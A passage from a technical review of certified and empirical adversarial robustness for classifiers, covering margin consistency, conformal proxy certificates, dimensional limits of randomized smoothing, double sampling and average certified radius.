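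The input-space margin equals $m(x)$ divided by the average rate at which $m$ falls on the way to the nearest boundary point, so how well $m(x)$ predicts robustness depends on how much this rate differs between inputs. If the rate is about the same for all inputs, ranking them by either margin gives the same order. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has a theorem of the same form, in which the ratio of the margin to a local Lipschitz constant controls the robust radius.

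*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) applies the $\sqrt2$ limit from the Lipschitz certificate to any image transformation. A transformation can change the label only if it moves the logit vector by at least the clean margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Measuring that movement requires running the model again for each transformation, so the clean margin alone isn't enough to determine whether the label will change.

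Ngnawé and colleagues suggest why the slope might be nearly constant. The last layer of a network is linear in the features from the earlier layers. If the classes' weight vectors are all equally far apart, the distance from an input's features to the nearest decision boundary is the log-probability margin divided by a constant. If the earlier layers are also a local isometry, preserving distances near each input up to one common factor, at least in the direction of the boundary, then the input-space margin is proportional to the log-probability margin, and the network is margin-consistent.

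Their measurements fit this explanation. Input-space margins correlated with the distance in feature space between an image and its closest adversarial example, and that distance correlated with the log-probability margin. These correlations don't prove a local isometry, because distances can correlate without being proportional. The assumption about the weight vectors matters little, since replacing the log-probability margin with the exact distance in feature space changed the rank correlation by at most 0.04 in any network.

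### How well the two margins agree in trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They measured distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value. Nobody can compute the exact distances for networks this large, so they estimated them on all 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches for the closest point with a different label.

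These estimates are upper limits, since a better attack might find a closer point. To check them, Ngnawé and colleagues used the estimates to calculate each network's robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255, then compared it with the result of AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They compared the two orders with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.7 means that 85% of the pairs agree, and 0.85 means that 92.5% do. The last column of the table gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile images at 8/255.

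| Networks | Rank correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| Exception: Ding and others' method | 0.28 | 83% |
| Exception: Xu and others' method | 0.43 | 83% |

For 30 of the 32 networks, the margin from one run is a good but imperfect indicator of fragility. The results were similar for five ImageNet networks (correlations of 0.63 to 0.78) and for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks (0.66 to 0.80).

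For the two exceptions, a threshold that catches nearly all the fragile images also flags most of the robust ones. Both networks were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input-space margin directly. Low robustness is not the cause, since the network with a correlation of 0.43 has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, the third highest of the CIFAR-10 networks.

Max-margin adversarial training, developed by Ding and others, adjusts the attack size for each training image. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found that this method leaves log-probability margins on attacked training images concentrated near zero. When margins are close together, small differences in slope can change their order, which may explain the low correlation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained with the same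 method against $\ell_2$ attacks has a correlation of 0.66.

Kanai and colleagues also use the slope explicitly. If $y$ is the correct class and $L_k$ is the Lipschitz constant of logit $k$, the label is safe within distance $\epsilon$ whenever the margin is at least $(\max_k L_k + L_y)\,\epsilon$. The constants are hard to compute, so Kanai and colleagues replace each one with the size of that logit's gradient at the input. Training methods that left many test images below this estimated limit had low accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the gradient at one point can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant, so an image above the estimated limit is not guaranteed to be safe.

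### Learning a better score from the features

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input-space margin from the classifier's internal features. They call its output a pseudo-margin. The network has five layers of 512 units. They used 5,000 training images, holding back 1,000 for validation, and minimized the squared error between the network's output and distances estimated with the attack.

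| Network and score | Rank correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and others, log-probability margin | 0.28 | 83% |
| Ding and others, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 51% |
| Xu and others, log-probability margin | 0.43 | 83% |
| Xu and others, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 33% |

The features therefore contain information about the distance to the boundary that the margin lacks. The repair is partial, since both correlations remain below those of the other 30 networks. It also requires thousands of attacks before deployment, although each new image still needs only one run of the classifier.

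Setting the threshold requires attacking some images, even for a margin-consistent network. At the same radius, the thresholds that detected 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across the CIFAR-10 networks, partly because the scale of the logits is arbitrary. Ngnawé and colleagues used a random subset of attacked test images to choose a threshold, then used that threshold to estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks.

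The threshold is less reliable on images that an attacker has already altered. Ngnawé and colleagues report that the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had margins far below the thresholds, so the method would flag them. But FAB searches for points at the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero by definition. An attacker with a larger budget could push the image further into the wrong class until its margin is high. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade the threshold to later work.

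### What a large margin means in standard and adversarially trained networks

Margin consistency is a finding about adversarially trained networks. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares such networks with standard ones. It uses ResNet-18 networks trained both ways, with three random seeds per method, and attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per color value.

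| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.5% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Typical log-probability margin | Large | Small, with many near zero and few above 5 |

In the adversarially trained networks, a large margin strongly indicated that the network would still classify the image correctly under attack. In the standard networks, margins had no predictive value at this attack size, because the attack succeeded on every image. Comparing average margins across networks would therefore be misleading, since the standard networks had larger margins but no robustness.

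The slope of the margin explains the apparent contradiction, because a standard network's margin can be large and still fall to zero within a tiny distance. Adversarial training lowers the margins but makes them fall much more slowly. The experiment leaves open whether a standard network's margins rank images correctly at much smaller distances. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to images of lung-cancer tissue, also describes the input-space margin as useful only for networks with adversarial training.

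Standard and adversarially trained networks also differ in which images they classify with confidence. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images within each class by the network's confidence. On average, 11.8% of images shifted by more than half of the ranking between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. A standard network's margins are thus a poor substitute for a robust network's.

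Making a network's margins small doesn't make it robust either. Seguin and colleagues trained a new network to imitate artificial logits, which combined the values from an adversarially trained network with the class order from a standard one. The new network classified 87.9% of clean images correctly and none under attack.

Margins on training images can mislead as well. Late in adversarial training, the margins on training images became almost as large as in a standard network, while those on test images stayed small. Thresholds should therefore come from images the network has not trained on.

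### Approving a prediction from one noisy score

A threshold on the clean margin comes with no guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to a threshold on one noisy copy of the input. Its proxy certificate approves a prediction if the network scores the predicted class above $\lambda$ on that copy. If the scores are softmax probabilities and $\lambda$ is at least one half, every other class has probability below $1 - \lambda$, so the log-probability margin on that copy is above $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, or about 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.9$.

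To set up the proxy for a radius $r$, the user takes four steps:

1. Collect $n$ unlabeled inputs of the kind that the system will receive. The experiments used between 200 and 500.
2. Run a standard smoothing certificate on each one and record whether it certifies radius $r$.
3. Draw one noisy copy of each input and record the score of its predicted class.
4. Choose the lowest threshold $\lambda$ that approves sufficiently few of the uncertified inputs.

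For a new input, the system finds the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies and draws one more copy. It approves the label if the score on the extra copy is above $\lambda$, and abstains otherwise.

Step 4 uses conformal risk control, a method for choosing a threshold from a sample so that the expected error rate on the next input stays below a limit $\alpha$. The threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of uncertified inputs with a score above } \lambda}{n + 1} \;\le\; \alpha_r = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

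The added 1 counts the next input as an error. The limit $\alpha_r$ is stricter than $\alpha$ because the calibration inputs are clean and the next input may not be.

The bound for votes also applies to a threshold on the score, as it does to percentiles of the margin. A perturbation of length $r$ can therefore raise an input's probability $\beta$ of a false approval to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) + r/\sigma)$. This function is concave, so its average over many inputs is at most its value at the average $\beta$. If the average probability of a false approval is at most $\alpha_r$ on clean inputs, it is therefore at most $\alpha$ under attack.

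With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit $\alpha_r$ is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 1.6% at 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. With 400 calibration inputs and a radius of 0.25, the threshold may approve at most five uncertified inputs. At radius 0.5, the user needs at least 244 calibration inputs before the proxy can approve any input. At 0.75, the formula requires about 1,200, more than the experiments used, so the basic method gives no result at that radius.

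### How the marginal guarantee differs from a proof for each input

The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the expected share of inputs that are approved but have their label changed by an attack is at most 5%. A proxy certificate could still be wrong every time on a particular image, as long as such images are rare enough. A smoothing certificate limits the probability of a false certificate for each input separately.

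The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of inputs, up to 17% of those approvals could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

Errors can concentrate in some classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy approved 47.0% of the images. Of the approved images, 6% had no smoothing certificate, compared with 12% of the approved cat and deer images. The errors also clustered just above the threshold. Images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth of images.

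The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets too, so the error rate can exceed the limit with an unlucky set. With 500 calibration images and a radius of zero, the error rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across sets. If the kind of input changes after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

These error rates include every approved image without a smoothing certificate, even if no attack could change its label, so the actual rate of changed labels should be lower. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tested the proxy on CIFAR-10 images under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers and found a false-approval rate below 1% at every radius above zero, although a stronger attack might find more errors.

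The proof assumes the label is the one the smoothing certificate protects, which is the true majority class. Near the edge of the certified radius, that class may have only slightly more than half of the votes, so the procedure's vote over 50 copies can return a different label.

### Results and cost on ImageNet

The main ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5\%$. The smoothing certificate used 2,000 noisy copies. In the table, "correct" means the approved or certified label matches the true label.

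| Radius | Smoothing: certified | Certified and correct | Proxy: approved | Approved and correct | Approved but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

A high score on one noisy copy is strong evidence of stability. At radius 0.25, 35% of all images lack a smoothing certificate, but only 3% of those the proxy approves do. A low score is much weaker evidence of instability, because at radius 0.5 the proxy rejects almost half of the images that smoothing certifies. Kumar and colleagues likewise found earlier that many ImageNet images have low softmax scores but large certified radii.

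The billion-parameter Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues also certify robustness with one run. Their best certified accuracy at radius 0.14 is 41.2%, below the proxy's 48.5%, but their guarantee is unconditional and holds for each image.

The proxy reduces the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. Both totals include the 50 runs that determine the label. The headline factor of 1,950 counts only the certificate, for which the proxy uses one run and smoothing uses 1,950. Calibration with 500 images takes another million runs, which is about as many as the system saves by certifying 510 images.

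A user can also run the full smoothing certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This approves at least as many images as smoothing alone, but the guarantee is still marginal, and the reduction in runs is much smaller than with the proxy alone. It takes 829 runs per image at radius 0.14, 2.4 times fewer than smoothing, and 1,512 at radius 0.5, 1.3 times fewer. Methods that stop sampling early would reduce the number of runs smoothing needs and narrow the proxy's advantage.

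More computation during calibration can improve the threshold. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, the user can bound the effect of an attack on each image separately instead of only on the average. For a vision transformer with a diffusion denoiser, this raised the share of approved images at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for smoothing. It also allowed the proxy to approve 38.9% of images at radius 0.75.

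The version that needs the least computation runs the network only once, using the same noisy copy for the label and the approval. Its calibration requires no smoothing certificates and counts an error when the proxy approves a noisy copy whose label differs from the network's label for the clean image. The guarantee then covers the noisy copy's randomized label, not a majority vote.

### The test on text

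*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also tested the proxy on AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics, with the language model RoBERTa-base. The noise deletes each token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed probability $q$. The smoothing certificate covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions, while the paper describes the proxy's guarantee as covering $r$ insertions.

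| Number of edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by smoothing | 89.3% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| Approved by the proxy | 70.7% | 45.2% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| Proxy's error rate | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The error rate stayed below the 5% limit, but the proxy lost much of the coverage after two or three edits.

The claim about insertions appears to be mistaken. The calibration assumes that an attack can multiply the probability of a false approval by at most $1/q^r$. This is true if the attacker deletes $r$ tokens, because the noise would have deleted the same tokens from the original text with probability $q^r$. Any outcome is therefore at least $q^r$ times as likely on the original text as on the shortened text.

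The bound does not hold if the attacker inserts tokens. A noisy copy that keeps an inserted token may be impossible to produce from the original text. The probability of a false approval can then rise from zero to as much as $1 - q^r$, so no multiple of the original probability can bound it. The proof therefore supports a guarantee against deletions, but the insertion results are only empirical.

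## What noise samples cannot show

The smoothing certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the input. The base network, which produces the recorded margins, can have large margins under noise and still switch labels after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input.

### A nearby error that noise almost never hits

Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly, and its log-probability margin under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. The network has one defect: the margin drops to −8 when six particular color values are each between 0.002 and 0.129 higher than in the original photograph. Noise raises any one of the six values by that amount 10% of the time, so it raises all six by that amount in one noisy copy in a million.

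A sample of 1,000 copies misses this pocket of errors 99.9% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 misses it 90% of the time. The pocket raises the true margin variance from 1 to 1.0003. If the network classifies all 100,000 copies correctly, the certified radius is 1.91. But raising each of the six values by one step on the 0 to 255 scale changes the network's prediction. This change has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt6/255 = 0.0096$, about 1/200 of the certified radius.

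The certificate is still correct. After the attack, noise samples land in the pocket about as rarely as before, so the vote hardly changes. The best solution is therefore to use the vote for every prediction, not only to calculate the radius. Some users can't do this, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) gives the example of physics simulations, where the output has to match the original model's.

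Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem for the base network. If the pocket involved twelve color values instead of six, noise would hit it once in a trillion copies, and a step of length 0.0136 would still flip the network's prediction. The margin on the clean image doesn't reveal the pocket either, so a network with many such pockets would not be margin-consistent. An attack that searches for the nearest error might find the pocket, but a failed search doesn't show that there is none. A known Lipschitz constant can rule the pocket out. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it can't fall from 8 to zero in a distance of less than 0.8.

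Sampling also leaves a small probability of a false certificate, usually 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. Doubling the number of noisy copies cuts it to 0.0001% for the same maximum radius, a smaller increase than they suggest, but no number of copies cuts it to zero.

### What an error rate under noise implies about nearby errors

Real networks mostly don't behave like the one with the pocket. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared, for each test image, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies with the distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified image that they could find using projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error.

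If the errors filled a half-space, the first measurement would determine the second. For an error rate $\mu$ at noise level $\sigma$, the boundary would lie at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, the predicted distance is 2.33σ. Ford and colleagues tested standard, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for most images the measured distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1. It could also have missed closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than measured.

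One ImageNet photograph of a panda shows how the prediction can fail. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the half-space formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 found by a targeted attack. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, labeled "indri" (a lemur). A half-space of errors at that distance would contain 38% of the noisy copies. Unless the network mislabeled the panda that often under noise, this error region is more like a small pocket than a half-space.

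The half-space prediction is an empirical pattern, but a related result holds for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all regions with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when it is expanded by a fixed distance. Expanding an error region of probability $\mu$ by a distance $t$ therefore gives a region with a probability of at least

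$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

This reaches one half at $t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. At least half of all noisy copies are thus within that distance of an error. If the reference class is the correct one, $\mu = 1 - p_A$ and the distance equals $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the certified radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The same vote share gives a lower bound for one classifier and an upper bound for the other:

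| | Smoothing certificate | Isoperimetric bound |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Smoothed classifier | Base network |
| Starting point | The original input | A typical noisy copy |
| Result for $p_A = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.5$ | No label change within 1.16 | For at least half of the copies, an error within 1.16 |

Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy copies to errors by attacking 1,000 copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the isoperimetric limit. Errors could therefore be much farther from typical noisy copies only if the networks made fewer errors under noise. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below one in 3.5 million.

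The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean input to an error. A network could be correct everywhere near the clean input and make all its errors farther out, where the noisy copies lie. In one such case, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than a standard one but was no more accurate under noise.

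Noise tests can still expose defenses that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that had seemed robust only because they made gradients too small for attacks to follow. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Noisy copies lie far outside the certified region

The length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of color values in the image. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.35 in both cases, so nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the original. The probability that a noisy copy falls within a distance of 1 of a CIFAR-10 image is less than $10^{-3700}$, so in practice no sample lands inside the region being certified.

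The certificate works because noisy copies of the original and attacked images are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone knows both images and sees a noisy copy of one of them at $\sigma = 0.5$. The best possible guess of its source is right 60% of the time for an attack of length 0.25, and 84% of the time for an attack of length 1. The base network can't tell them apart any better, which limits how much the vote can change.

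The same geometry makes small adversarial perturbations less surprising. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an input at $\sigma = 0.1$, so the nearest error is 0.23 from that input. A typical noise vector has length 0.17 with three input coordinates, but 5.54 with the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, which is more than 20 times the distance to the error.

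High dimension also weakens the guarantee in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where an attack can change every color value slightly. A change of $\epsilon$ in each of the $d$ values has an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Color values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius implied by an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
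| $\ell_2$ radius needed to cover changes of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 doesn't cover changing every color value by one brightness step. Covering the usual test size of 8/255 with 100,000 noisy copies would require a noise level of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, even if every copy voted for the same class.

### Can a different kind of noise avoid the limit?

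Several research groups proved in 2020 that changing the noise distribution doesn't remove this dependence on dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* proves this for a large class of distributions with independent noise in each coordinate. For an $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to $1/d^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which is $1/\sqrt d$ for $\ell_\infty$.

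Yang and colleagues proved a more general result, which allows any noise distribution and even a different one for each input. They require two things of a smoothing method:

- If a class has a vote share of at least $\frac12 + s$ at some input, it keeps at least half of the votes everywhere within a radius $\epsilon$.
- For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least $\ell$.

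The second condition excludes noise so strong that it makes every input look the same. If $s/\ell$ is below a fixed constant, the two conditions together limit $\epsilon$ to order $1/\sqrt d$ for $\ell_\infty$ and to a constant for $\ell_2$. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on $d$.

The second condition is quite demanding for $\ell_\infty$, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1 may differ in a single color value, and few classifiers need to distinguish such images. If the noise level instead grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, the noise hides a change to one value, but two images that differ moderately in every value can remain distinguishable, because their $\ell_2$ distance also grows as $\sqrt d$. The $\ell_\infty$ radius then needn't shrink.

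So far, networks haven't tolerated noise that grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies $\sqrt d$ by seven, so a noise level of 0.25 would have to become 1.75. The diffusion-based classifier of Carlini and colleagues already drops to 60% accuracy on ImageNet at a noise level of 1.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculated how much noise an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee requires. Let $\delta$ be the lead in vote share above which the method must guarantee an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$ for every possible base classifier. The average variance of the noise per color value must then be at least

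$$\frac{\epsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1 - \delta}{\delta^2}$$

For ImageNet, with a radius of 8/255 and a lead of 0.5, the theorem's minimum standard deviation is 0.61, which today's smoothed classifiers can handle. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18 for the same guarantee. Both figures grow as $\sqrt d$, which is why Blum and colleagues describe dividing the $\ell_2$ radius by $\sqrt d$ as almost optimal. But at this image size, Gaussian smoothing uses about 30 times as much noise as the theorem proves necessary.

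*Completing the Picture* (2021) extends the limits to the $\ell_2$ norm for continuous noise distributions symmetric about zero. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates one of the earlier paper's bounds as roughly $5/\sqrt d$ times a quantile of the noise length. Gaussian noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. The $\ell_2$ limit therefore shrinks with dimension only if the noise length must grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$. Training on noisy images helps because it lets the network tolerate longer noise.

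One response is to reduce the dimension. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features with little statistical importance that attackers could exploit. A classifier that takes input only from this space is unaffected by any part of a perturbation outside it. The other response, which Yang and colleagues suggest themselves, is to collect more information about the base classifier than one vote share.

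### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collects a second vote share under a different noise distribution. The certificate then has to hold only for base classifiers that match both shares, which excludes some of the worst cases.

The main theorem assumes a property called concentration, which means that the base network makes no errors on noisy copies whose noise is shorter than some length $T$, such as the median length of Gaussian noise. The second distribution contains only noise shorter than $T$, so the correct class wins all its votes. This rules out the half-space from the usual proof, which would include errors with short noise vectors.

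Ordinary Gaussian noise is unsuitable here because its vectors all have nearly the same length. Li and colleagues use a generalized Gaussian distribution whose vectors have the same average squared length but vary much more in length. With their ImageNet settings and $\sigma = 0.5$, 80% of the noise vectors have lengths between 128 and 251, compared with 193.5 to 194.5 for ordinary Gaussian noise.

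Under these assumptions, and for sufficiently large $d$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ this formula gives 0.55 for CIFAR-10's dimension and 3.9 for ImageNet's. The corresponding $\ell_\infty$ radius is $0.02\sigma$ in any dimension, so the theorem avoids the earlier limit, but at this noise level the guaranteed radius is only 2.6/255.

A finite sample can't establish that a network makes no errors on short noise. If all 50,000 copies in the second sample are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 0.015%, and the certificate must allow for the worst placement of those errors. Li and colleagues found in simulations that this uncertainty quickly suppresses the growth of the certified radius with $\sqrt d$.

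The measured gains are therefore modest. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) later tried other distributions with the same method in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for networks trained with noise, using the best of three noise levels at each radius.

| Noise and method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
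|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gaussian, one vote share (Li and colleagues) | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Generalized Gaussian, double sampling (Li and colleagues) | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Modified generalized Gaussian, double sampling (Shu and colleagues) | 50.8% | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary Gaussian, double sampling (Shu and colleagues) | 51.6% | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

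For the generalized Gaussian, double sampling raised certified accuracy at every radius. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a reproduction attempt, obtained similar figures. On CIFAR-10 with the consistency penalty and $\sigma = 0.5$, it reports 34.2% at radius 1, compared with 35.2% in the original.

Shu and colleagues trained all their networks on generalized Gaussian noise, but ordinary Gaussian noise still did best. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the standard certificate, does as well as their method or slightly better. This is probably because real networks don't fully satisfy the concentration assumption. Shu and colleagues proved that one change to the shape of the noise distribution should increase the certified radius if the assumption holds, but the opposite change worked better in their experiments.

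### Changes that pixel distance does not measure

Many harmless changes to an image are larger than its certified $\ell_2$ radius. Raising every color value by 5 on the 0 to 255 scale barely alters a photograph, but the change has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet, with colors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If neighboring pixels typically differ by 0.05 on that rescaled range, shifting an ImageNet picture sideways by one pixel produces a change of length about 19. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) also warns that guarantees based on $\ell_p$ norms are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

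Good performance under noise doesn't reliably carry over to other changes either. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on several kinds of image damage:

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Standard training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The noise-trained network was also 57% accurate on images with the strongest Gaussian noise in the test, but only 10% accurate on the same noisy images after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and the compression errors were not chosen to fool the network.

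The best solution is to randomize the change that matters. For rotation, the smoothed classifier can take a vote over copies rotated by random angles. Suppose the angles are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning class gets 97.7% of the votes. The half-space argument then works in one dimension and guarantees the label for rotations of up to 20 degrees. A real certificate must also allow for the small errors from rotating a grid of pixels. The certificate covers only rotation, so a picture that is both rotated and foggy needs another guarantee.

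Text has no natural $\ell_2$ distance between sentences, so certificates like the one for news articles in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* count edits, which are a poor measure of change in meaning. A paraphrase can keep a sentence's meaning while replacing most of its words, which puts it far outside a radius of five edits. Inserting "not" is a single edit, and a certificate that covers it guarantees the same label for a sentence with the opposite meaning. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) develops joint certificates for inputs that combine continuous parts, such as images, with discrete parts, such as text, but these still depend on a chosen measure of change for each part.

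### When the input has already been attacked

A deployed system usually has no information about whether someone altered an image before it arrived. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacked image can have a certificate too. Suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary is a distance of 1.0 from the original image. An attack of length 2.0 straight across the boundary produces an image that the classifier mislabels with a certified radius of 1.0, the same as the original's. Its margin distribution also looks just as stable.

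When an attack has a known size limit, a certificate can establish that the attack hasn't changed the prediction. If an attacker can change an image by less than 1.0 and the received image has a certified radius of 1.0, the original lies inside the certified region, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label. Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate is too pessimistic in such cases. The prediction for the original image may still be wrong, and testing noisy copies of the received image can't detect that.

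## Summarising robustness over a test set

A certified radius describes one input, so to compare classifiers, researchers certify a whole test set and summarise the radii. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a chosen value. Plotting it against that value gives a falling curve. The average certified radius (ACR) summarises the curve in one number, the mean radius with wrong predictions counted as zero.

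The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Suppose a classifier labels three of four images correctly, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The misclassified image counts as zero, so the ACR is 1.8/4 = 0.45. Certified accuracy is 75% up to radius 0.2, 50% from 0.2 to 0.5 and 25% from 0.5 to 1.1, so the area under the curve is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.45.

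*MACER* (2020), which introduced the training method of that name, was the first paper to evaluate with ACR. It argues that curves are hard to compare unless one classifier is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, a network trained with MACER has a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.5 and 43% at 0.75, while an adversarially trained network has 57% and 47%. The MACER network ranks higher by ACR, with 0.556 to the other's 0.538.

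All these measures also depend on which images are in the test set. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between methods can be due to chance.

### Why the average favors easy inputs

In this section $p_A$ means the vote probability of the correct class. With unlimited votes, an input adds $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ to the total if $p_A$ is above one half, and nothing otherwise. The same formula makes some improvements count far more than others:

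| Increase in $p_A$ | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added radius | 0 | 0.25σ | 0.44σ | 0.76σ |
| Share of lost votes removed | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

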